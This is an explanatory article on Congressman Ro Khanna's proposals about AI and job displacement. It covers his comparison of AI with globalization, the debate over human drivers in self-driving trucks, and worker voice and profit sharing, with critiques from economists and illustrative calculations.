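# Ro Khanna on AI, job displacement and workers' share of the gains

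## Khanna's comparison of AI with globalization

Ro Khanna is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives whose California district covers a large part of Silicon Valley. Since 2023 he has argued that companies should use artificial intelligence to make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that employees should have a say in how their employers adopt it and share in the gains. He supports much of this argument by comparing AI with globalization. He says the Democratic Party let globalization ruin factory towns in the 1990s and is now close to making the same mistake with AI.

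He makes this case even though he represents the district where Apple and Intel have their headquarters, as FedScoop's *Rep. Ro Khanna wants AI wealth to be redistributed* notes. Khanna told Paul Krugman in *Talking With Ro Khanna* (2026) that the companies in "my district and the surrounding area" have a market value of about $18 trillion, almost a third of the US stock market, while families in East San Jose struggle to pay for rent and child care. He is a native of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, which Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley's Khanna on Why Democrats Lost Tech* (2025) describes as a political bellwether. He worked in Barack Obama's Commerce Department from 2009 to 2011, lost his first race for the Silicon Valley seat in 2014 and won it in 2016 with heavy support from technology companies and venture capitalists. He calls himself a "progressive capitalist", which in practice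 has meant celebrating the industry's inventions while asking for higher taxes on its billionaires.

Khanna's book *Dignity in a Digital Age* (2022) was already a response to globalization. He wanted to move digital work out of the big technology hubs and into places that had missed out on it. *A Manifesto for Dignity in a Digital Age*, The Nation's review of the book, lists its proposals for tax incentives, grants and a National Digital Corps modeled on the Peace Corps. The plan assumed there would be digital jobs to spread around. Four years later, Khanna told Krugman that AI could take entry-level jobs, including those in software and customer support.

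### Augmentation and displacement

Augmentation means using AI to help a worker do more or better work while staying in the job. Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks to a machine or program. For example, an electric cable stripper augments an electrician's work by letting her wire a building faster than she could with a hand tool. A robot that installs the cable by itself displaces her from that work.

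Khanna draws here on Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. Fortune (2026) reports that Acemoglu has spent almost two decades studying whether new technologies replace workers or create new tasks that raise their value. Khanna borrows his general argument that companies, researchers and governments, rather than the technology itself, determine which happens, and that they can choose badly. In a February 2026 Fox News op-ed, Khanna cited Acemoglu on how the tax code treats workers and digital tools, and called for AI that "augments human capability".

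The current form of Acemoglu's idea is stricter than Khanna's version. The electrician example comes from *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), in which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson sort technologies into five types and find that only one, technology that creates new tasks, is clearly good for workers. Ethernet networks and fiber optic cable created new tasks for electricians, who had to learn to plan, install and maintain them. The effect is large over time. The three economists cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

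Plain augmentation, as with the cable stripper, can raise or lower pay, depending on whether the rise in output outweighs the fall in price. Suppose the electrician wires ten rooms a day at $50 a room, and the new tool raises that to twenty rooms. If competition then pushes the price down to $20, her daily takings fall from $500 to $400. If the price falls only to $30, they rise to $600.

A worker can keep her job and still lose most of what made it well paid. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool for aircraft maintenance that directs technicians so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the repairs. The airline still needs people in the hangar, but it no longer needs to pay for their training and certification. This is a problem for Khanna because a rule that keeps a human in the loop, by requiring a person to be present or to decide when an automated system acts, can save a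 job without preventing its wage from falling. He often talks as if keeping a human in the loop were the same as augmenting that human.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market will underinvest in pro-worker AI, partly because leading firms expect higher returns from automating expertise and partly because the AI field treats surpassing all human abilities as its highest goal. Gans, an economist who was "very much annoyed" by the paper, wrote that he doesn't know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that anyone does. His objection has merit, at least for legislators. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that most real technologies combine several of their five types, and a tax credit for "augmenting" software would require an official to decide which software qualifies.

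### The New York Times essay of January 2024

Khanna compared AI with globalization in a New York Times opinion essay on January 4, 2024. According to India Currents' summary, he began with the 1990s and 2000s, when American lawmakers and global leaders promised that globalization would create jobs and make consumer goods cheaper. It did create wealth, and Khanna counted Silicon Valley's technology magnates among the winners. Elsewhere, he wrote in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, it left "shuttered factories and rural communities that never saw the promised jobs materialize". In a Foreign Affairs essay republished by his office, he put the losses since 1998 at five million manufacturing jobs and nearly 70,000 factories.

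Khanna wrote that the dominant wing of his own Democratic Party put private-sector growth first in the 1990s, "letting the chips fall where they may", and ignored the warnings of Paul Wellstone, Russ Feingold and Bernie Sanders. Voters could forgive that once, he wrote, "just not twice". He argued that there would be less room to correct course this time, because the Industrial Revolution took at least half a century, whereas AI was arriving "at lightning speed".

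He concluded from this that workers need "a decision-making role in how and when to adopt technologies" and must profit when companies use them. His examples were a California bill on self-driving trucks and the Hollywood strikes of 2023.

Even so, Khanna did not oppose AI. He credited it with "tremendous benefits": higher productivity, personalized medicine and education, and more efficient use of energy. He also wrote that generative AI could help people with few resources or little experience learn new skills quickly, which is close to the strongest argument that Acemoglu and colleagues make for it.

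Speed is the weakest part of the argument. Khanna warned that in 2024 AI could replace tens of thousands of workers at hundreds of companies, a small number compared with five million factory jobs. He has since used the Industrial Revolution to make an argument that doesn't depend on speed. He told Krugman in February 2026 that Britain built enormous wealth for 60 years while working-class wages failed to rise. Krugman agreed with the history and called the technology "capital biased", meaning that it favored the owners of machines over the people they might have hired. He added that people like him tend to dismiss such warnings, and that too much complacency might now be a real danger. If the Industrial Revolution is the right precedent, even a slow transition can hurt workers, and the outcome depends on who collects the gains.

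The history of trade gives good support to Khanna's remedy. Washington responded to the losses from trade mainly by helping displaced workers afterwards. According to a commentary from CEPR, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, this aid was "one or two orders of magnitude too small for the job", or between a tenth and a hundredth of what was needed. Workers who saw that happen have reason to want their say over AI and their share of its gains settled before the technology is introduced.

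### Dean Baker's reply

Dean Baker, CEPR's co-founder and senior economist, replied within a week in "The Really Big Lie on Trade Policy", which Radio Free (2024) carried on January 10. Baker likes Khanna and shares his aims, but in the version at CEPR he objected to the phrase about letting the chips fall.

Baker argues that the government deliberately put American factory workers into competition with low-paid workers in developing countries. As economists predicted, this eliminated millions of manufacturing jobs, lowered wages in those that remained, and pulled down pay for less-educated workers in general. Doctors and dentists remained protected from foreign competition over the same years. Baker (2016) had earlier asked why no free-trader in Congress wanted to change the rule that foreign doctors must complete a US residency program. The government also made patents and copyrights longer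 and stronger, which raised the incomes of people who held them or worked for those who did. Baker calls these policies together "a deliberate policy of upward redistribution".

Sanders, one of the men Khanna credits with foresight, describes the trade deals in much the same way. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, from his Senate office, he draws his own parallel between trade and AI and says the deals did exactly what their backers intended.

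Baker is right about this, and his point changes the substance of Khanna's argument. Khanna presents a choice between stepping in and leaving the market alone. If the rules on patents, licensing and trade already determine who faces competition, the choice is between different sets of rules, and Congress would still be favoring some people over others even if it passed no AI law.

Baker's account also raises a doubt about profit sharing. He says the profit share of national income hardly changed between 1980 and 2000, when most of the upward shift in income took place. The money went from other wage earners to high-end professionals, well-placed technical workers, Wall Street and top executives. Giving machinists a share of company profits would have done little about that. But Baker's figures stop in 2000. Acemoglu and colleagues note that labor's share of the US economy has fallen over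 the past two decades, so Khanna's demand for a share of profits fits the present better than the period he compares it with.

The sharpest disagreement is over professionals. Baker hopes that AI will let a nurse practitioner diagnose at least as well as a doctor, and that it will replace many highly paid people in fields such as drug development. If patents don't restrict use of the results, most people would then get cheaper health care and legal services. Acemoglu and colleagues call technology like the nurse's diagnostic tool "expertise-leveling" and rate its effect on workers as ambiguous, because the nurse gains but the doctor faces new competition. Baker is content with that trade because he thinks policy had inflated the doctor's pay. Khanna's principles don't settle the question. They would give everyone at work a formal say over new technology, including radiologists, who might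 not use it to lower their patients' bills.

Much of Khanna's argument holds despite Baker's criticism. Baker doesn't dispute that factory workers were harmed, but he thinks Khanna understates the government's role. If the government shaped trade deliberately, it can do the same with AI, as Khanna wants.

Testimony by Acemoglu, the economist Khanna relies on, poses a separate difficulty for the comparison. In November 2023 he told the Senate that automation had caused more than half of the surge in US wage inequality, and perhaps as much as three quarters, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. His estimate makes trade a secondary cause of the national wage gap and suggests that earlier automation is the nearest precedent for AI. Trade may still have closed the factories in a particular town, since national wage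 inequality is a different measure. Khanna has moved some way toward Acemoglu's view. In WNYC Studios' *Representative Ro Khanna on Elon Musk and the Tech Oligarchy*, after the 2024 election, he spoke of people left out of globalization and of automation, and he paired the two again in a speech in April 2026.

### Whom trade exposed and whom AI exposes

Trade hurt manufacturing workers, most of whom had no college degree. The harm was concentrated geographically, because a plant closure also hurt the surrounding town. AI affects people whose jobs were supposed to be safe. Jacobin's *The Rise and Fall of the Knowledge Worker* (2025) describes workers who handle information as the intended beneficiaries of globalization, now under pressure from generative AI and a brutal job market. Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, warned in an op-ed quoted by AlterNet that AI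 threatens the urban professional class on which the Democratic Party depends.

Khanna also told Krugman that a Stanford paper had found 16 percent more unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI. The Stanford economists reported a relative fall in employment, so he had the measure slightly wrong, but they share his worry about first jobs. Truck drivers are as exposed to AI as factory workers were to globalization. In 2024, Khanna's answer was solidarity between blue-collar and white-collar workers. That coalition would be harder to hold together than he allows if Baker is right that one group gains when the other's services get cheaper.

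Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects this pessimism about jobs. At an event with Khanna in April 2026, he said that AI will raise employment overall, and gave the example of a carpenter whom AI has turned into an architect (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). That change could also expose existing architects to new competition, as in Baker's example of the nurse practitioner.

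One difference between trade and AI supports Khanna's argument. When a factory moved abroad, part of its payroll went to foreign workers, beyond the reach of American taxes and unions. Much of the money from AI goes to companies in and around his district, where Congress can tax it.

### Khanna's main statements on AI and work

- **April 26, 2023.** Asked about AI by Albergotti (2023), in *Rep. Ro Khanna on AI worries*, he mentions jobs only in passing, beside disinformation and cybersecurity.
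- **Second half of 2023.** He tells FedScoop that workers should have a voice in adopting AI and a share of the wealth.
- **January 4, 2024.** The New York Times essay compares AI with globalization.
- **March 2024.** He is working on possible tax credits for AI companies that give employees a stake, according to a news item on the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna site.
- **September 17, 2025.** He calls for a "future workforce administration" for young people at a Washington summit, covered in Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025).
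- **February 19, 2026.** In the interview with Krugman he backs human drivers on self-driving trucks and a large federal program to hire young people.
- **February 26, 2026.** The Fox News op-ed lists seven principles for AI.
- **April 8, 2026.** He publishes a manifesto in The Nation, *AI for the People* (2026).
- **April 14, 2026.** He presents his "new economic patriotism" at the National Press Club in *Beyond The Epstein Class* (2026).
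- **May 2026.** He tells graduates at Suffolk University that AI must serve workers, not billionaires, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- **June 26, 2026.** He records a second interview with Krugman (2026), who puts AI, Elon Musk and a proposed California wealth tax on the agenda.

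## Human drivers on self-driving trucks

Khanna's most specific demand about AI and jobs is that every self-driving truck have a person in the cab. He first took this position by backing a California bill, and he has since defended it in several ways that don't fit together well.

### Assembly Bill 316

Assembly members Cecilia Aguiar-Curry and Laura Friedman introduced the bill, AB 316, in January 2023. It would have kept self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds off California's public roads unless a "human safety operator" was on board. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2023) would have required that person to know how to run the vehicle and shut it off, and to have the same qualifications as the driver of an ordinary truck of that type.

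News reports disagreed about how long the rule would last. Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks* described a five-year ban on testing without a driver, while FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* said human monitors would have become permanent. The bill set a minimum of about five years and no end date. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to report on safety and jobs by January 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever came later. The legislature then intended to hold a hearing, and the DMV could not license trucks without an operator until a year after that, and only if the legislature and the governor expressly agreed. The report also depended on the legislature voting money for it, so lawmakers could have kept drivers in the cab indefinitely by not acting.

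The bill passed the Assembly by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 22, 2023. Both margins exceeded the two-thirds needed to override the veto, but the legislature, which had not overridden one since 1979, let the deadline pass.

In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) wrote that the bill was unnecessary because the DMV had held authority over autonomous vehicles since 2012 and could suspend or revoke a company's permit. He directed the state's labor agency to spend 2024 working with unions and companies on ways to soften the technology's effect on drivers' jobs. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, which represents many truckers, said Newsom would "rather give our jobs away in the dead of night."

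California still barred heavy autonomous vehicles, so the veto did not put driverless trucks on the road. A year later, Newsom (2024) rejected a nearly identical bill in *AB 2286 Veto Message*, noting that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing and that California was the only state actively prohibiting it. He also said the bill's backers had refused several rounds of amendments from his office.

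### Khanna's position from 2024 to 2026

Khanna defended AB 316 on safety grounds in his January 2024 essay on AI and globalization. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that drivers considered it "currently an unnecessary risk" to run large trucks with nobody on board, especially in extreme weather, in hazardous conditions or with heavy cargo. He said that nobody understood these risks better than drivers, and that it was "both foolish and insulting" to suggest drivers would invent risks to protect useless jobs.

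Drivers know things that an engineer could miss, such as how a loaded trailer behaves in a crosswind. But a driver can be sincere and still have a livelihood at stake, and finding out how often a particular automated system fails on ice requires test results, not just experience driving on it. The word "currently" also matters, since a risk that exists in 2024 might be gone by 2030.

By December 2025, Khanna reportedly favored a transition period over a permanent requirement for human drivers. In an interview with the technology show TBPN, he backed requiring drivers for roughly five years while their work shifted toward supervision, handling unusual situations and managing logistics. This account comes from TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025), a machine-made summary, so the wording may not be his.

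Khanna's 2026 statements set no time limit on the requirement for human drivers. In February he wrote for Fox News (2026) that "Human drivers must remain," and in his April manifesto he wrote that they "must remain in charge." He went further on a tour of western Pennsylvania, telling Geanous, "I am not for driverless trucks" (*In steel country, Silicon Valley's Ro Khanna pitches AI safeguards*). He may still have a transition in mind and be leaving it out of short remarks, but a voter who heard only the 2026 statements would expect a permanent rule.

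### Safety measure, delay or job guarantee

If the rule is a safety measure, it should end once trucks drive at least as safely without a person as with one. Khanna weakens the safety argument for the rule by granting in his manifesto that self-driving trucks "improve safety and efficiency". He could still argue that software and a human together are safer than software alone. That is plausible, and companies could test it, but he has offered no evidence for it.

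A delay can be worthwhile even if the trucks are safe, because it gives drivers time to retire or retrain and gives young people warning not to enter the trade. Five years would let a 60-year-old driver work until retirement, but a 35-year-old would need a new occupation. The supervisory jobs Khanna describes will replace driving jobs one for one only if each truck keeps its own supervisor. If one person in an office can watch ten trucks, most of the jobs will disappear when the rule expires.

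To defend a permanent guarantee, Khanna has to argue that the public should keep paying for drivers after the trucks can run without them. One argument is that shoppers would each pay a little, while drivers would otherwise lose a great deal, much as factory workers did from trade. But if the aim is to protect drivers' incomes, paying them to retrain or retire early might cost less than paying them to stay in the trucks. The December version, a delay with a plan for the drivers, is the easiest of the three to defend.

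Khanna often supports the rule by comparing truck drivers to airline pilots, who still fly heavily automated planes. The comparison holds for bystanders, because people in nearby cars, like people under a flight path, have not agreed to take part in a test, and an 80,000-pound truck can kill them.

Trucks differ from planes in other ways. A truck in trouble can pull over, which a plane at 30,000 feet can't do. AB 316 would have kept an existing requirement that an autonomous vehicle be able to come to a complete stop if its operator doesn't take control. An airline also spreads the cost of two pilots over a hundred or more passengers, whereas a trucking company has to cover the cost of a driver from one load. Airliners once carried navigators and flight engineers too, but airlines stopped employing them as instruments and computers took over their work. Pilots stayed because regulators and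 airlines thought flights needed them. Aviation's history therefore supports keeping truck drivers for as long as safety requires it, which is less than Khanna now asks for.

### The number of drivers and the telephone operators

In February 2026 Khanna put the number of truck drivers at 3.5 million. He said 3.6 million in April and 4 million in Pittsburgh. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks in 2024. Adding people who drive lighter delivery trucks, including those who also sell what they deliver, brings the total to around 3.5 million. His two lower figures are reasonable for truck drivers of every kind, but many of them drive vans and small trucks around town. Self-driving truck companies are concentrating on highway freight, so his Pittsburgh claim of "4 million people out of work" greatly overstates the near-term threat.

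The TBPN summary contains a larger error. It reports Khanna as saying that commercial drivers make up roughly 10 percent of the US workforce, compared with about 2 percent for telephone operators when their work was automated. Three and a half million drivers are about 2 percent of American workers. A figure near 10 percent would fit the Bureau's whole category of transportation and material-moving jobs, which includes warehouse laborers.

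The figure for operators also seems to have been taken out of context. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, found that telephone operation accounted for about 2 percent of jobs among young women, not among all workers. In census counts from the period, operators were only about half a percent of all workers. Both of Khanna's percentages are therefore far too high, but his comparison still holds, since trucking's share of the workforce today is about four times what telephone operation's was.

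The research by Feigenbaum and Gross is still the best evidence available for his argument. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. It converted cities at different times, so the two economists could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They also followed individual women from one census to the next. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

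Young women who came of age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as those before them. Growth in clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs made up for the lost positions. But ten years later, the existing operators were more likely than operators in other cities to have moved to a lower-paid occupation or stopped working.

This history supports Khanna's concern for current truck drivers. They may well have a harder time than the operators did, since many are middle-aged and have spent years in one trade. The history gives much less support to keeping a driver in every cab forever, because the generation after the operators mostly found other work. A policy based on it would protect today's drivers, perhaps with guaranteed pay or a first claim on new jobs, and let the occupation shrink as they leave.

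### The industry's reply and the cost of a driver

Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, thinks drivers don't need this protection. *California Gov. Newsom is right* (Farrah, 2023) cites a study sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that projected up to 35,000 added jobs a year over three decades. Farrah also pointed to a shortage of about 78,000 drivers, which he said could double by 2031, and to a federal forecast that freight volume will grow 50% by 2050. His list of new occupations includes remote assistance specialists, vehicle technicians and terminal operators. He promised today's truckers that they could still make a living driving.

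The 35,000 figure covers employment across the country. Total employment can rise while truckers lose work. Telephone operators lost work, but employment rose for the women who came after them. Most drivers could not take some of the jobs Farrah lists, such as engineering and mapping. He is probably right about the next few years, because the driver shortage he cites is large enough for the first several thousand driverless trucks to enter service without layoffs. But the shortage equals less than 4 percent of heavy-truck drivers, too few to offset the automation of most long-distance freight.

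The two sides also disagree about how a driver requirement would affect the technology. Aguiar-Curry argued that requiring a human operator would not stop anyone from testing or deploying autonomous trucks. In testimony quoted by Land Line's *California Senate advances autonomous trucks restriction* (2023), she said the only motive for removing the operator was profit at the expense of safety and jobs. Farrah told Smart Cities Dive that the bill was a "preemptive technology ban" and would lock in a status quo in which more than 4,400 people had died on California's roads in a year. That number covers all road deaths, most of which did not involve heavy trucks.

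Farrah has the better argument on the economics. Aurora Innovation, a leading developer of autonomous trucks, aims to charge carriers at least 85 cents a mile for its automated driver when they supply their own truck, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). If a human driver costs a carrier 95 cents a mile in pay and benefits, a 240-mile run from Dallas to Houston costs $228 with the human and $204 with the software. Replacing the human would save the carrier $24, but a law requiring both would raise the cost to $432.

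Self-driving trucks would still have some benefits with a human operator aboard. Fewer crashes would save money, though probably not enough to pay for a second driver on every trip. Khanna's wording rules out letting the operator sleep while the truck drives, because a sleeping operator is not "in charge". That loses the faster deliveries a truck could make by continuing past the 11 hours that federal rules generally let a trucker drive in a shift.

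Most carriers facing this bill would keep their ordinary trucks and drivers. That would protect jobs by keeping the technology out, whereas Khanna wants AI to help drivers do their work and says the point of his program "is not to slow innovation". AB 316's version of the rule had one advantage for workers, since requiring a fully qualified driver would have made it harder for companies to use a cheaper attendant instead.

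### Driverless trucks and the law in late 2026

Driverless trucks now operate commercially, but the business is still very small. Aurora's vehicles had covered 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). The carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system, and Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of the year. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. Its manufacturing partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

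Competitors are close behind. Kodiak AI said in September that it would launch its driverless long-haul trucks by year-end, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The company said its safety case, the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough to operate, was 93 percent complete. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had started a service in Texas.

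No federal rule has required these companies to keep a person in the cab, so Khanna's national version of such a rule would need new federal action. States can act first, but federal vehicle-safety regulations override California's vehicle code where the two conflict. This helps explain why Khanna, who told TBPN that meaningful federal AI legislation was unlikely, opposes letting the federal government override state AI laws.

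California has moved the other way. On April 28, 2026, the DMV lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, and prepare a safety case, before it can apply to operate commercially. The rules therefore require a human driver until the first stage of testing is complete. This addresses much of what Khanna wrote in 2024, but the rules do not set aside any time for drivers to adjust.

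Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*).

The California Teamsters sued on August 5 to have the regulations repealed. The Teamsters (2026) contend that the DMV evaded laws requiring it to study and publish the economic effects, and that it failed to consider the danger to other motorists. In their complaint, quoted by Missoula Current, they warn that self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers in the state. AB 316 would have required the DMV to report on employment before any truck ran without an operator. The union is asking a judge in Alameda County to enforce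 a similar duty under existing law. DiFeliciantonio (2026) pointed out in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that the dispute will probably pass to Newsom's successor.

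## Workers' say over AI and their share of the profits

A driver requirement would help people in one occupation. For other workers, Khanna proposes a formal say in whether and how their employer adopts a technology ("worker voice"), and a share of the profits.

He gave an early version of this in an interview with FedScoop, probably in the second half of 2023. He wanted workers on the boards of AI companies, labor representatives on technology committees in government and elsewhere, and bills giving public and private employees a say in adopting AI. He also wanted agencies to consult rank-and-file federal employees when introducing AI tools.

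### How much power each proposal would give

Consultation gives workers the least power. If a federal agency planned to use AI to draft decisions on disability claims, it would have to inform the staff who handle claims and hear their objections. Those staff might well know which cases the software would get wrong, but the agency could go ahead anyway. In March 2025, after the interview, President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many agencies, which took away one of the main ways for federal employees to enforce a promise to consult.

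A technology committee could offer no more than that, or much more, depending on whether it can make decisions or only give advice and on how many of its seats go to labor, neither of which Khanna specified.

Khanna cosponsors a bill under which employees would elect at least a third of the directors of every listed company, with one vote per employee, according to PolicyRisk's *Reward Work Act*. On a board of twelve with four worker directors, those four would learn of plans early and could argue and vote against them, but the other eight could outvote them. Boards also spend most of their time on strategy, budgets and chief executives, and seldom discuss which software a call center uses.

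Khanna did not ask for a veto. Hollywood's writers won one, though a narrow one.

### The Hollywood writers' settlement

The Writers Guild of America struck against the major studios for 148 days in 2023, and Khanna joined its members on a New York picket line that August. The studios had first rejected the guild's AI proposals and offered annual meetings about technology instead. After the strike they agreed to binding rules on AI, and 99% of voting members approved the contract, as Michigan Public (2023) reported.

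The central rule, described in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material. This protects writers' pay. Without the rule, a studio could have a chatbot produce a screenplay, hire a writer to fix it, pay her the lower fee for a rewrite, and use the chatbot's draft to reduce her credit. Under the contract, the studio must treat her as the first writer, so using the chatbot first doesn't lower her fee.

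A company can't require a writer to use AI software, and it has to tell her if any material it gives her came from AI. She may use AI only if the company consents and she follows its policies.

The contract leaves studios free to experiment with AI-generated scripts. It doesn't settle whether anyone may train AI models on writers' work. The union only "reserves the right" to argue that the contract or other law prohibits this (WGA, 2023).

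The next contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and WGA (2026) announced that 90% of voting members had approved it. It keeps the 2023 rules and adds one on AI training. According to the summary from WGA (2026), a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can then ask to discuss the license, including payment for writers. The guild can't block the license, and the contract doesn't guarantee writers a fee.

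The rules seem to have held so far. Written By, the guild's magazine, reported that the guild had met every major studio individually, as the 2023 contract requires, and had seen no evidence that studios were generating written material with AI or assigning writers to work on such material. This is encouraging, but the guild depends largely on studios' disclosures and members' reports. Nor does it prove that the contract caused the studios to hold back. They had another reason to do so, because US law does not grant copyright in material that AI writes by itself.

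Writers have lost work despite the 2023 rules, which determine what a studio owes the writers it hires but don't require it to hire any. The guild's 2026 summary describes an "industry contraction" that has reduced the number of jobs, though it doesn't attribute the contraction to AI.

### Bargaining at every large company

By April 2026 Khanna wanted bargaining over AI across the economy, writing in his manifesto that "every large company must bargain with its workers". Unions and elected representatives would make sure that displaced workers moved into new roles and that the extra output per hour from AI led to higher wages, profit sharing and shorter workweeks.

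A week later, in his National Press Club speech, Khanna called for worker ownership and said employees must share in profits "through stock or defined benefits". Stock gains value when the company does well, but a worker who holds a lot of it can lose her job and her savings in the same bad year. A defined-benefit pension promises a set payment whatever the company earns, which makes it safer but an odd way to share profits.

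In May he gave the Bucks County Beacon an example of what bargaining would change. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had laid off 14% of its workforce, and he asked whether its workers had any say over their severance, their possible new jobs or how the company would use AI.

Few American workers have a union to do this for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026) put membership at 5.9% of private-sector workers in 2025, compared with 32.9% in the public sector. Some of the lowest rates are in office industries where AI can do much of the work: 0.8% in finance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. Among workers aged 16 to 24, whose first jobs Khanna worries about most, the rate is 4.7%.

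When the Beacon's interviewer asked whether this was a problem, Khanna replied, "It absolutely is." He said that unions are the ideal, but that workers without one should still have representatives who bargain for them.

That answer would require a change in the law. To prevent sham unions, the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or fund organizations that bargain for their workers. Khanna's representatives would therefore need independent elections, their own money and protection from being fired. They would also need a way to pressure the company. The writers could stop production for five months, but an elected committee with no strike fund might have little leverage.

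Khanna hasn't explained what would happen if talks failed. Under current law, a company with a union must bargain in good faith but need not agree to anything, and after a genuine deadlock it can usually impose its last offer. The duty to bargain also doesn't cover every decision. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain over the effects of closing part of its business, such as severance, but not over the decision to close it. The Court reasoned that managers may have "great need for speed, flexibility, and secrecy".

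Employers can make the same argument about AI, and it has some merit. If one company installs a customer-service system in March while its competitor negotiates until December, the competitor could lose the contracts that pay its workers' wages. A deadline for talks would reduce that risk, as would letting the company run a trial while it bargains over jobs and pay.

Another answer is to bind competitors to the same terms. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores bargaining across a whole industry and boards that set industry-wide minimum standards. Either would suit Khanna's aim better than thousands of separate negotiations, since no domestic company could undercut its rivals by refusing to share the gains, though foreign competitors still could.

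The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* supports bills such as the PRO Act that would make it easier to form unions. The institute, which is close to the labor movement, points out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement by AI. This approach builds on organizations that already know how to negotiate, but it would do little in the short run for the 94% of private-sector workers who don't belong to a union.

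### Four ways to use a 20% gain

In a video by Russell and Hirschfeld-Kroen, a software engineer named Kenny tells Khanna that AI has given him more work but no extra pay. When Khanna asks who is benefiting, a former Verizon employee says the CEO is.

A hypothetical firm shows what there is to bargain over. It has 100 workers, who each earn $1,000 for a 40-hour week. Each hour of work brings in $30 after the cost of materials, so the firm takes in $120,000 a week, pays $100,000 in wages and keeps $20,000 as profit. AI then raises output per hour by 20%. The figures below leave out the cost of the software.

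| Use of the gain | Workers | Weekly hours | Weekly pay per worker | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Layoffs | 84 | 40 | $1,000 | $36,000 |
| Shorter hours | 100 | 33⅓ | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Higher pay | 100 | 40 | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| Profit | 100 | 40 | $1,000 | $44,000 |

The last two rows assume that the firm can sell 20% more at the old price. If customers want only as much as before, the 20% raise would use up the firm's entire profit, and the real choice is between layoffs and shorter hours. Khanna seldom mentions whether demand will grow, yet this largely determines what a union could win.

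Shortening hours shares the gain most evenly, but it leaves the owners with none of it. A firm that expected this would have no financial reason to buy the software, so in practice workers and owners would have to split the gain.

If the firm in the last row gave its workers 10% of its profit, each would get $44 a week, far below the $200 raise in the row above. After layoffs, the same rule would give about $43 to each of the 84 remaining workers and nothing to the 16 who were laid off. Profit sharing could even give those who stay a small reason to accept the layoffs. Khanna's demand that displaced workers get new roles therefore matters more to them than his demand for a share of profits.

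### Evidence on board seats, profit sharing and shorter weeks

Germany offers a close test of the one-third rule in the Reward Work Act. Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. A reform then dropped the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker directors did not raise pay above what similar workers earned elsewhere, and did not lead companies to pass on more of their gains as wages. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, contrary to the common fear that such directors deter investment, and the share of income going to capital rose.

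Finland tried something closer to Khanna's committees. From 1991, a law gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees the right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (2021), by Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, compared companies covered by the law with others before and after it took effect. Productivity rose slightly, while pay, job security and other measures of job quality improved a little at most.

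These studies give employers little basis for saying that a minority of worker directors would wreck a company, and give Khanna little for expecting such directors to raise pay. Board seats therefore look like a weak way to move money to workers. They could matter more in the case Khanna has in mind, because neither study covers a technology that might replace much of the workforce.

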